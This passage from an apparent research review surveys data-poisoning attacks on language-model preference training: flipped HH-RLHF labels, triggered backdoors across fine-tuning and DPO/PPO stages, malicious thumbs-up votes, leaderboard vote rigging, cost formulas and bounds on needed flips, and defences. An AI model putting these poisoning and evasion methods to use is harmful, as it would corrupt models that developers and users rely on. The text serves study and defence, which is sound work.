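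In the experiment, the customer wanted to reduce hate speech and supplied 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF. The classifier marked 25% of them as containing hate speech. Flipping the labels on a quarter of the marked pairs, about 390 pairs or 6% of the dataset, reduced the accuracy of one small reward model from 65.7% to 63.7%. Flipping the labels on all the marked pairs reduced it to 59.1%. The researchers then trained three versions of GPT-2, the largest with 762 million parameters, against the poisoned reward models. The answers from these versions mostly received lower scores from a clean reward model, though the pattern differed between models.

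This is weak evidence about the size of the effect. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the clean reward models used to measure the damage were unreliable, agreeing with the human labels on only about two-thirds of pairs. Entezami and Naseh say that human evaluation would be better.

The attacker in this experiment, a company that runs a customer's training, has no need to flip labels because it could change the finished model directly. But a corrupt vendor could also read the whole file and reverse labels on a chosen topic in the data it delivers, and an insider with write access could do the same to the training data. An intruder at a vendor might be able to as well, if credentials like those stolen from Mercor allowed changes to files. Of the experiments in this section, this one best matches what those attackers could do. They wouldn't have to write any new text, and a vendor could find every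 pair about one subject in minutes.

A tampered library is also plausible. The malicious versions of LiteLLM that led to the Mercor breach stole passwords, but someone able to publish a malicious version of a training library could make it alter data instead.

### Poison in two training stages

Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data and the preference data together. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* separates the two stages. The attacker adds the same trigger phrase in both. In the fine-tuning data, the attacker replaces refusals with harmful answers, and in HH-RLHF's harmlessness data, the attacker flips the labels of pairs that contain the trigger.

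The paper compares budgets by adding the two poison rates together. This is misleading, because the fine-tuning rate refers to just 4,500 examples of refusals, while the preference dataset has about 42,500 pairs. Converted to approximate counts, the results for Qwen3 1.7B, trained with DPO, look like this:

| Poisoned fine-tuning examples | Poisoned preference pairs | Total | Harmful answers with the trigger |
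| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 (4%) | 0 | 180 | 0% |
| 0 | 640 (1.5%) | 640 | 92.8% |
| 23 (0.5%) | 425 (1%) | 448 | 100% |
| 90 (2%) | 210 (0.5%) | 300 | 60.8% |

The 23 well-placed fine-tuning examples more than made up for about 215 preference pairs. The poisoned fine-tuning examples had no effect on their own, because clean preference training suppressed the backdoor they had planted. A modest number of flipped labels brought the backdoor back, so clean training hadn't removed it completely.

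With PPO, the dependence was stronger. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect on its own, although Rando and Tramèr's backdoor appeared at that rate. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data also had almost no effect. Poisoning both produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in Qwen3 1.7B. The authors call this a "single-attacker illusion", in which a developer who tests each dataset separately could conclude that both are harmless.

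The experiment suggests that separate attackers would not help each other by accident. When the two stages had different triggers, as they would if two attackers worked independently, neither trigger benefited from the other stage's poison. After PPO, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect. The combined attack therefore requires a shared trigger, which means either one attacker with access to both datasets or two who coordinate. A vendor that sells a developer both example answers and comparisons would have that access, as would an insider or a rater hired for both kinds of work, but the publisher of a single preference dataset would not.

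Findings differ on whether honest training suppresses a planted behaviour. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen a dormant backdoor planted with less than 1% of the fine-tuning data. Its fine-tuning examples were exam questions, school mathematics and database queries, not harmful requests. One plausible explanation for the difference is that honest preference labels directly penalise harmful answers, whereas a reward that doesn't penalise the planted behaviour may let it strengthen.

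Giving up preference labels shuts out attackers who can only supply judgements, but not those who can write records. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data can plant a backdoor even when a fixed rule scores the answers.

### A preference the chatbots learned but rarely acted on

Someone who publishes a poisoned dataset still has to persuade a developer to use it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes attracting developers with data that raises a model's score on a popular test. (A different team ran the fake-accounts experiments.) The attacker creates a benchmark or supplies a training dataset, and so has the same powers as an open-dataset publisher. With ordinary fine-tuning, all 30 combinations tested improved the benchmark score and also planted a backdoor, which worked on 82% to 100% of test inputs.

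Preference training gave a very different result. The team poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO run on HH-RLHF, more than in most of these experiments. In each poisoned pair, the prompt was about AI, the chosen response took a negative view of AI, and the rejected response gave similar information without the opinion. They then counted negative answers to new prompts about AI:

| Model | Before training | After training | Poisoned pairs where the model favours the chosen response |
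| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1% | 30% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 7% | 99.6% |

The last column is puzzling because both models had learned the attacker's preference almost perfectly, at least on the pairs they trained on, but their own answers seldom reflected it.

Wu and colleagues suspect that DPO's loss is responsible. The loss rewards a wide gap between the two responses, and a model can widen that gap by making the rejected response much less likely, without making the chosen one likely enough to appear. Fine-tuning, by contrast, directly raises the probability of the wanted answer. This explanation fits Baumgärtner and colleagues' results, where the planted answers were also in the fine-tuning data. It also means that the high scores on poisoned pairs that several papers report for reward models can greatly overstate the effect users would see.

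These are single runs on two fairly small models with one kind of trigger, so neither the 30% nor the 7% figure should carry much weight on its own. *PoisonBench* also used DPO without poisoning the fine-tuning stage, and a 3% poison rate was enough to make some models mention a name most of the time. An added phrase or a single name is probably easier to learn than an opinion about a whole subject, which is closer to what an attacker who wants to shift a chatbot's views would need it to learn.

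The benchmark gain is also a less convincing lure for preference data. Qwen's score rose by 18.3 percentage points compared with the model before any preference training, but the other 90% of the pairs, which came unaltered from HH-RLHF, could account for that gain. A developer who tried the original dataset might have seen the same improvement and had no reason to prefer the poisoned one.

### Why everyone poisons HH-RLHF

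All six of the preference experiments above use HH-RLHF, as do several of those that assume a malicious rater. It is free and well known, and its harmlessness part contains pairs in which one response is worse in a way that matters, so a researcher can create a dangerous label by swapping two fields. Researchers also use it partly out of habit. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* uses it to follow Rando and Tramèr, and BenchDoor adapts its method from *PoisonBench*. There are few suitable alternatives because most large developers don't release their preference data.

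The six experiments all use HH-RLHF, which makes their results easier to compare but means they aren't six independent pieces of evidence. HH-RLHF's responses come from Anthropic's models of 2021 and 2022, and its labels are noisy. More consistent honest labels might resist the poison better, or they might make a smaller amount of it easier for the model to learn. Results might also differ on a preference set like Olmo 3's, in which a strong model writes one response and a weak model the other, but none of these experiments tests one.

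A developer is also unlikely to train a chatbot on an altered copy of HH-RLHF alone. Developers in 2026 have little reason to rely on that one dataset, and comparing the copy with the public original would expose every changed record, however natural the text looks. Poisoning open data is more realistic in a large mixture, where an attacker could add a few thousand preference pairs and the developer would have no original to check them against.

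The experiments are a better model of attacks on private datasets, which the papers rarely mention. A vendor supplying 50,000 comparisons made to order, or an employee preparing the final training file, could alter the records with a script, as the researchers did with HH-RLHF. The developer might detect an employee's changes by comparing the training file with the files the vendor delivered, if it kept them. If the vendor made the changes before delivery, the developer has no clean copy to compare.

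## Experiments that assume an ordinary user

A user of a deployed model, like most of the raters who produced HH-RLHF, can choose the prompts and judge the answers but can't write the answers. Anthropic had paid for its raters' labels and intended to use them. A user's thumbs-up may never reach the training data, although the GPT-4o episode is evidence that some do. But a user doesn't have to pass a screening test and may be able to open a second account in minutes.

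### An animal that doesn't exist

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested whether one user's votes could make a chatbot repeat a false claim. A vote can only reward an answer the model gives, and a model would not normally describe the "wag", an animal the researchers invented. Their simulated attacker therefore words the prompt so that the model sometimes produces the false statement and otherwise produces a harmless one, then gives a thumbs-up when the false one appears. The prompt has to allow both answers because rewarding an answer that was already certain would change the model very little.

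The researchers first checked that models would produce the false statement often enough. GPT-5 did so in 43% of attempts, Qwen2.5 7B in 47% and Zephyr 7B in 68%.

They then trained Zephyr on 2,000 records, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from UltraFeedback. They used KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which resembles DPO but learns from single answers marked good or bad, as with thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. When asked which of two statements about the wag was correct, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% of the time afterwards. The figure was 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question the attacker wanted to corrupt.

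A model guessing between two options would be wrong half the time, so the 51% result means that the model had lost its near-certainty that wags aren't real, but not necessarily that it had learned the false claim. The 65% result is better evidence that it had learned the claim.

A second test used false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. Before training, the model already chose the false headlines 34% of the time. This rose to 81% with 200 poisoned records among 2,000, and to 73% with only 100 poisoned records and 10,000 clean ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned records matters more than their share, though other researchers dispute this for preference data in general. Hillel's team suggests that the clean records fail to counteract the poisoned ones because most are unrelated to them. It is realistic for clean records to be unrelated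 to an invented animal, but many real users ask about the stock market, and some of them would vote against a false answer.

The model's score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who relied on such tests wouldn't notice the attack.

### Most of the effect disappears in free text

People seldom ask a chatbot to pick between two prepared statements. When Hillel and colleagues instead asked what a wag was, or what had happened in the financial news, the models mostly gave the answers they would have given without the attack, even when 2,000 of 5,000 training records were poisoned.

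| False behaviour and training method | Poisoned records | Chosen in multiple-choice tests | Produced in open-ended answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented animal, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65% | little or no effect |
| Financial news, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 81% | little or no effect |
| False claims, KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | not given | 16% |
| Insecure code, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal, DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% or 16% | 5% |

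The 16% in the third row required poisoning half of the training data, which no individual user of a large chatbot could do. The researchers call that experiment preliminary. They expect enough poisoned votes to eventually overcome the model's earlier knowledge, but 16% at such a high poisoning rate is weak support for this.

One likely reason for the gap is that the multiple-choice test resembles the attack. Both show the model the false statement, and the model only has to favour it, whereas an open-ended question requires the model to produce the claim unaided. The two columns also come from differently trained models. For the open-ended tests, the researchers used a fifth of the learning rate and three passes over the data instead of one, because the model might otherwise have collapsed.

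A separate experiment shows how much weaker a user's attack is because the user can't write records directly. The researchers put the plain question, the false answer and a thumbs-up into 200 of the 2,000 records. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. A vendor or the publisher of an open dataset could add such records, but a user has to wrap the question in instructions that make the model answer falsely. Much of what the model learns seems to stay tied to those instructions.

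Insecure code is the important exception. The attacker rewarded programs that connect to a website without checking that it is genuine, which could let someone intercept the data. In open-ended coding tasks, 60% of the poisoned model's solutions had this flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. This fits the GPT-4o episode, in which user ratings strengthened the model's existing habit of flattery. An attacker could therefore more plausibly strengthen a bad habit the model already has than plant a new claim.

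The results for DPO were much weaker. The paper reports 11% "relative to" the model before training, which could mean that the false choice rose to 11% or by 11 points from 5%. The researchers call this effect comparable to the 51–65% they found with KTO, which is hard to accept on either reading.

### What the simulated votes leave out

The researchers generated these votes with a script instead of collecting them through a product. The script paired prompts with prepared statements and assigned the ratings, and every rating went into training. The researchers acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate, and they contacted major developers about the attack.

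Their simulation doesn't limit how many votes one account can contribute or remove near-duplicates. Removing near-duplicates could matter a great deal, because the poisoned prompts are variations on a few patterns about one subject. Varying the wording made no significant difference in the multiple-choice tests, but it might make the prompts harder for a duplicate filter to find. OpenAI's InstructGPT team removed prompts that shared a long opening passage as early as 2022.

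A developer with hundreds of millions of users may also train on only a small sample of their votes and may discard votes that look unreliable. Finally, KTO trains the model directly on each vote, whereas OpenAI described the thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o as one of several reward signals. If a developer combines signals this way, it might take many more false votes to change its chatbot's behavior. So the experiment gives a reasonable idea of what 200 votes could do if they all reached training, but not of how many votes a user would have to cast.

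### Poisoning with prompts alone

*The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker even less power. Users supply prompts that the developer reuses in PPO, but they don't supply ratings.

The attack exploits the reward model's mistakes. The attacker looks for prompts that lead a model to give a toxic answer that earns a high score, and adds a common trigger word, such as a politician's name. If the developer trains on these prompts, PPO reinforces toxic answers to prompts containing that name. A user can't see the developer's models, so the researchers used an old open model, GPT-2, and a public classifier of offensive language as stand-ins. In one version of the attack, they picked suitable prompts from a collection. In the other, they added computed text to each prompt to steer the model towards the intended answer.

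By one estimate, 2 to 10 users could poison 1% of a set of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts, because the average InstructGPT user contributed about 38 prompts. Even one user might be enough, since InstructGPT's cap of 200 prompts per user ID is 1% of 20,000. But this assumes that the developer keeps every prompt the attacker sends.

The results are uneven. For Llama 2 7B, these are the average toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of answers to prompts with the trigger:

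| Poison rate | Picked prompts | Prompts with computed text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| 1% | 0.138 | 0.254 |
| 5% | 0.169 | 0.179 |
| 10% | 0.168 | 0.184 |
| 20% | 0.203 | 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.204 | 0.217 |

The paper's most striking figure, a 227% rise in toxicity when the trigger is present, comes from the 0.254 at a 1% poison rate. Poisoning five times as many prompts made the answers less toxic than they were at 1%. A real effect of that size should not shrink when the attacker adds more poison, so chance variation between training runs may explain part of the rise. On another model, with 2.7 billion parameters, the picked prompts made triggered answers slightly less toxic than clean training did on one dataset (0.189 against 0.200) and much more toxic on another (0.201 against 0.056).

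The reward models in these experiments were small public classifiers for hate speech, toxic comments or sentiment, which are probably easier to fool than a large reward model trained on preference pairs. Chen and colleagues concede that the attack depends on toxic answers getting past the reward model, and that it would be hard to carry out on a large scale against a chatbot that refuses many of the prompts. The experiments show that prompts alone can have some effect, but they are weak evidence about chatbots in 2026.

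### Votes on public leaderboards

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by its visitors' votes and releases some of those votes as preference data. Researchers have mostly studied the ranking, because a higher place can bring a developer publicity and customers. Their findings are useful here because a poisoner would have to get false votes past the same defences.

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) found that making 10% of the votes dishonest moved each of three test models by more than four places in the ranking. They also pointed out that the site did not verify its users.

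In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked out the cost, using about 1.7 million past votes. A cheating voter has to recognise the unnamed target model by its answers. A simple classifier based on word counts did this with over 95% accuracy for most models. The simulated attacker then voted for the target whenever it appeared:

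| Change in rank | Votes cast | Prompts submitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

If the site had no defences, building the classifier would be almost the only expense, at about $440. The site already had some defences, including bot detection, and its operators told the researchers they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

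The attacker submitted far more prompts than votes because the target seldom came up. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) avoided this waste by also rigging matches between other models. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to calculate all the scores jointly, so a vote between two other models can also help the target, for example by lowering a close rival's score. With 20,000 simulated votes, the target rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker rigged only the target's own matches.

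Two 2026 papers showed that the attack could take even less effort. Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, trained a language model to recognise the target's answers, which reduced the prompts needed by 19% on average. Voting against competitors as well as for the target took about 70% fewer prompts than voting only for the target. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (November 2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, reported that fewer than 2,000 rigged votes in a set of 100,000 could move many models two or three places.

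Fleisig and colleagues also found that the number of manipulations needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. The main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so 2% of them would be more than 100,000. *LLM Hypnosis* reports the opposite for training, where extra clean records gave little protection. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because every honest vote about the target or its rivals on a leaderboard counts against the attacker, whereas most clean training records have nothing to do with the attacker's claim.

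An insider who can change stored votes needs about half as many corrupt votes as a user who can only add new ones. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, calculate how many corrupt votes a ranking is guaranteed to withstand, at a chosen level of confidence. Suppose one model beats another in 600 of 1,000 votes. A user would have to forge 200 votes to bring them level, but an insider could flip 100. In real data from the site, the ranking of clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. But when the researchers tested every pair of models together, the method could not guarantee at all that GPT-4o ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

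### From rigging a ranking to poisoning a dataset

Poisoning the released preference data is easier in one respect than raising a model's rank, because the attacker doesn't need to know which models they are judging. Someone who wants to reward insecure code, for instance, can vote for it wherever it appears. In the attack that took a model from fifth to first place, only about one prompt in 66 led to a vote, whereas a poisoner could use nearly every prompt that produces two suitably different answers.

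Getting the votes into the release is harder. If the site published a random 140,000 of five million votes, the attacker would have to cast about 3,600 to get 100 of them published, and about 50,000 to make up 1% of the dataset. The attacker could manage with fewer by learning which period or type of vote the site planned to publish.

Fleisig and colleagues describe another tactic, in which the attacker asks the kinds of questions that the favoured model answers unusually well, such as questions in a particular language, and always votes for the better answer. Adding up to 10,000 of these votes raised some models by up to 15 places, and as few as 500 could move a model. A check for false labels would find nothing, since the votes are all honest. The researchers warn that the skewed prompts would also distort any later evaluation that reuses them. The prompts might distort a chatbot trained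 on the votes too, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Limits on accounts and votes

Huang and colleagues express the cost of rigging a leaderboard as a formula:

`cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector`

N is the number of actions the attacker needs, and m is the maximum number one account can take. The half-brackets mean rounding up. The other terms are the costs of an account, an action and the classifier. A login requirement raises the cost of an account, a vote limit lowers m, and a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) raises the cost of each action.

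With a limit of 100 prompts per account, an attacker would need 2,060 accounts to submit the 206,000 prompts needed to reach first place. At an assumed price of $1 per account, they would cost $2,060, which would inconvenience a company but hardly stop it. Rejecting repeated prompts looks like a much stronger defense, because Huang and colleagues estimate that preparing a new prompt and a classifier for it costs $2.20, or about $453,000 for 206,000 prompts. However, Min and colleagues found that their classifier still worked on prompts it hadn't seen in training, so an attacker may not have to pay $2.20 for every prompt.

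The same reasoning applies to ratings inside a chatbot, where the share of votes used in training matters as well. Suppose a developer counts at most 50 votes per account between training rounds and samples the votes at random:

| Share of votes used | Accounts needed for 100 poisoned records | Accounts needed for 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 2 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |

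The limit and the shares are assumptions, since developers don't publish the real ones. But even this fairly generous limit would stop the attacker in the 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis*, a single user who changes the model for everyone. It wouldn't affect most honest users, because few people rate 50 answers. The limit works best combined with sampling, because if the developer used every vote, two accounts could supply the 100 false financial records.

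Detecting suspicious voters is less reliable. Huang and colleagues compared each voter's choices with those of normal users. The test detected attackers who voted at random when their target model was absent, but not those who voted in line with the public ranking. Publishing a slightly altered ranking made these attackers detectable, but it also misinformed everyone else.

Min and colleagues tried three defences:

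- Suspending accounts that abstained many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest attack.
- A statistical test for unusual voters worked at first, but the detection rate fell to 20% when about a fifth of the attacker's votes were ordinary ones.
- Discarding votes against a clear favourite reduced the gain, yet the best attacks still moved the target six or seven places under the strictest setting.

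These three defences would probably be even weaker against someone poisoning preference data. They flag voters who favour particular models or produce unlikely winners. A person who rewards a brand name or a coding flaw in any model's answers might show no such pattern. A limit on votes doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's aim.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend verified logins so that a manipulator would have to coordinate many people. Such logins would stop one person with a script, but not a company that pays a crowd or a political movement whose supporters each cast a few votes from their own accounts. Huang and colleagues accept that a site could hardly prevent a well-funded attacker from hiring many users.

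## Theory of how many labels an attacker must change

Suppose 1,000 comparisons in a preference dataset involve the same two answers, and raters favour answer A by 700 to 300. An attacker who wants answer B to win must flip 201 labels, which leaves A with 499 votes and B with 501. If the dataset has only ten such comparisons, split 7 to 3, three flips are enough. In a dataset of 42,500 pairs, the poison rate is 0.47% for 201 flips and 0.007% for three, though each attack reverses one result.

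Flipping 201 labels changes a 700–300 split in favor of A to 499–501, which only just reverses the preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the original split gives A a lead of about 0.85 in score, while the new one gives B almost no lead. Making B win as clearly as A did would take 400 flips. An attacker who adds labels instead of flipping them needs 401, about twice as many, to give B a bare majority of 701 to 700.

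Honest comparisons don't contain the attacker's secret trigger, so a single poisoned pair is enough for a majority among the comparisons that do. But one pair won't train a backdoor, because the model has to learn that the trigger matters, and honest labels on similar prompts without it train the opposite preference.

An overall poison rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many honest pairs cover the same topic. Very few raters may also label a rare topic. If a malicious rater judges all of a project's questions about Hungarian tax law, there are no honest votes to overcome.

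With DPO, the choice of comparisons can affect the result even when every label is honest. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs an example with three answers and unlimited honest comparisons. Depending on how often each pair of answers is compared, DPO can produce the desired result, the opposite result or no change. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also warns against using DPO when the dataset covers the possible answers poorly. In principle, a vendor or dataset publisher who decides which comparisons to include could exploit this without falsifying any labels.

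Real datasets contain thousands of different pairs of answers and rarely compare the same pair 1,000 times. The model learns from what the pairs have in common, so the formal results replace votes with features, which are numbers that describe each response. The main theorems assume that the features are fixed and that training changes only the weight on each one. In real training, the features usually change too.

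### Adding pairs to a dataset

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who adds pairs until training produces the chatbot the attacker wants. Training settles where the pulls of all the pairs balance. At the attacker's target, the honest pairs usually pull away, so the attacker has to add enough pairs to cancel that pull, and each added pair can supply only a limited amount. For RLHF with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, this many pairs, rounded up, are always enough:

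`added pairs = (λ‖w‖² + 2n‖w‖) / 0.28`

Here n is the number of honest pairs, w is the vector of feature weights in the reward model the attacker wants, and ‖w‖ is its magnitude. λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights, and 0.28 is the most that one added pair can contribute.

The number grows in proportion to n, but it is an upper bound, so the attacker may need far fewer. With 42,500 honest pairs, ‖w‖ = 1 and no penalty, the formula gives about 300,000 added pairs, seven times the size of the original dataset. The experiments with triggers succeeded at poison rates of 5% or less.

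This bound does not prove that an attacker needs to add a number of pairs that grows linearly with the dataset, although the later paper *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites it as showing this. Nika and colleagues do prove a lower bound for DPO, but it subtracts n, so it shrinks as the honest data grows and eventually falls below zero. As they point out, the bound is uninformative once it is negative.

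The same problem affects their comparison of the two training methods. They conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the attacker's target moves further from the starting model, whereas experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues suggested that DPO was easier to poison. Their conclusion rests on the DPO lower bound, so it does not apply when the dataset is large and the change in behaviour is modest.

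Nika and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the honest dataset, the starting model and the training method, and who can write a response with any features the attack requires. Only an insider is likely to meet all of these conditions. A vendor or the publisher of an open dataset can write responses and knows the data it supplies, but has to guess the rest.

### The fewest flips that will do

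An attacker who can only flip labels has less freedom, but different sets of flips can have the same effect. Suppose a reward model's only feature were response length. Flipping one pair whose responses differ by 200 words would have the same effect as flipping two pairs that differ by 100 words each, so the attacker could save a flip by choosing the 200-word pair.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, turn this into a general method. They start with any planned set of flips and search for the cheapest set that gives the same reward model. They also prove a limit on the saving:

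`minimum flips ≥ (sum of squares of the entries of Pd) / (largest entry of Pd)`

The list d records the planned label change for each pair. P removes the part of d that the model's features do not capture, and "largest" means largest in absolute value. In tests on artificial data, the bound was about a quarter to a third of a practical estimate of the number of label changes needed. The attacker could reduce that number most when pairs far outnumber features, because more combinations of flips then have the same effect.

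The researchers applied the method to RankPoison, the attack from *RLHFPoison* that makes answers longer, after it had flipped 5% of the labels. They trained the chatbots with DPO and compared the length of their answers with those of clean ones:

| Dataset | Model | Flips saved | Extra length with all flips | Extra length with fewer flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 30% | 55% | 27% |
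| HH-RLHF | Llama 2 7B | 30% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 2 13B | 20% | 163% | 127% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 13% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 7B | 11% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 13B | 8% | 25% | 37% |

On HH-RLHF, a 30% reduction takes the attack from about 8,000 label flips to 5,600. The attack also became weaker there, so some of the reduction may come from doing less damage. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 pairs, the method did not reduce the number of flips because the models had more features than training pairs.

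Kusaka and colleagues describe their attacker as an annotator and call this arguably the most realistic scenario. But their attacker also has the whole labeled dataset and knows how the reward model is built, neither of which is true of a rater.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives a simpler lower bound for DPO. With fixed features, a flip changes a pair's pull on the model by the same amount throughout training, so the attacker has to find flips whose combined effect cancels the pull of the original data at the target:

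`flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)`

Here ‖g‖ is the strength of that pull, and β is the constant in DPO's score. One flip can cancel at most 2β of the pull. In the 700–300 example, suppose the two answers are as different as the features allow and the starting model favours neither. The pull at a tied score is then 400β, so the bound is 200 flips, exactly the number that produces a tie. With a 7–3 split, the bound is two flips.

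When a trigger has its own feature, honest pairs don't counteract it, however many there are. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model does, and that penalty doesn't grow with the dataset. Under the same formula, the number of labels an attacker must change can therefore grow with the dataset or stay constant, depending on whether the new honest pairs affect the attacker's target.

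The bound also lets a developer rule out some attacks. If ‖g‖ is greater than 2βK, no K flips can reach the target exactly. A smaller ‖g‖ doesn't guarantee that K flips can reach it, since the available pairs may not combine in the right way.

| Result | What the attacker changes | What the attacker must know | Who could know it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nika and colleagues | Adds pairs | Honest data, starting model, training method | An insider |
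| Kusaka and colleagues | Flips labels | Whole dataset, reward model's features | An insider, or a sole vendor that guesses the model |
| *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack* | Flips labels | Whole dataset, features, training settings | An insider, or a sole vendor that guesses the model and settings |

The publisher of an open dataset is in a similar position to a sole vendor if a developer trains on that dataset alone. Raters and product users don't have the required knowledge in any of these cases. The lower bounds still apply to them, because knowing less can't let an attacker succeed by changing fewer labels than the minimum.

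### What robust training can guarantee

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* examines how much an attacker can change the outcome of DPO if the developer prepares for up to K flipped labels. Its simplest method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs whose labels would have the most effect if flipped. That effect depends only on how much the features of the two responses differ, so the developer doesn't need to know which labels are false. The guarantee holds for any K flips, whatever the attacker knows.

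In its loosest form, the guarantee is that the average pull on the model differs from that of the full honest dataset by at most:

`β × (4K/N + 2K/(N − K))`

N is the number of pairs. The first term is the effect of throwing away good data, and the second is the effect of false labels that remain. With 2,125 flips among 42,500 pairs, the limit is 0.31β, or about 15% of the strongest pull any dataset could exert. With the same number of flips among a million pairs, the limit is less than 1% of that maximum.

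Even in a large dataset, a small change in the average pull can be a large change for a rare topic. The proof limits how far the finished model can move by dividing by a quantity that reflects how well the data covers its least-covered feature. If few pairs contain that feature, the quantity is small and the guarantee is weak. The guarantee also covers only flipped labels, not a rater who writes a trigger into new prompts.

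The developer has to choose K in advance. If K is too low, the guarantee doesn't apply, and if it is too high, the developer discards useful honest pairs. In the paper's experiments, trimming helped most when the flips fell on high-impact pairs. An insider would target those pairs, while a rater's flips would mostly fall elsewhere. A softer version of trimming keeps every pair but gives the high-impact ones less weight.

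Other guarantees assume that false labels are mistakes. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proves that training on flipped data can have the same optimum as training on clean data if the loss correctly models the pattern of flips. Tired or careless raters may flip labels in such a pattern, but an attacker has no reason to follow it.

### Poison count or poison rate

Souly and colleagues provide the best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

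They found much the same in supervised fine-tuning, where they taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. A formula they fitted to the results implies that 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. If the rate were what mattered, 30 would have become 3,000. (Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the results about as well.)

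They didn't test reward models, DPO or PPO. They also note that earlier studies of poisoning after pretraining, including Rando and Tramèr's and *PoisonBench*, didn't examine how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The experiment with thumbs-up votes in *LLM Hypnosis* also suggested that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but it compared only a few mixtures and used single rated answers rather than preference pairs. None of the experiments on preference pairs covered so far keeps the number of poisoned pairs fixed while the dataset grows a hundredfold, so whether the number also matters more in the data that raters produce is still unknown.

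The fine-tuning experiment is hard to apply to preference data because of how its dataset grew. Souly and colleagues always included as many honest refusals as poisoned examples, and when they enlarged the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, nearly all the new ones were harmless instructions unrelated to the attack. In that case, the coverage argument also predicts that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant. A larger preference dataset, however, would normally contain more honest comparisons about harmful requests as well.

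Honest examples that are relevant to the attack can weaken it substantially. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, then trained it further on German questions with English answers. With 100 of these examples, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. They may have been more effective because they came after the poison instead of being mixed with it.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, about 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to plant a backdoor with a success rate above 90%, but later clean preference training suppressed it. The number of examples that works in fine-tuning may therefore not predict whether a backdoor survives the preference stage. Wu and colleagues also found in the BenchDoor experiments that a model can learn a preference without often acting on it.

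In fine-tuning, too, an attack's success depends on which examples are poisoned as well as how many. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the number of poisoned examples fixed in three attacks on Llama 3 8B and changed only which examples were poisoned. Success ranged from 3% to 80%.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a reason why small amounts of poison can work, and why theories with fixed features may underestimate the danger. It studies a classifier with a single artificial neuron, which doesn't learn from preferences. With fixed features, cutting the poison rate to a hundredth means that the trigger has to be ten times stronger. If the classifier can learn a feature that detects the trigger, the trigger has to be only about three times stronger. This doesn't quite imply that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough, because the trigger would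 still have to strengthen slowly as the dataset grew.

### What larger datasets mean for one rater

Whether growth protects a developer also depends on who does the extra work. This table compares the two theories for equal raters, using a 5% rate and a count of 250 as examples:

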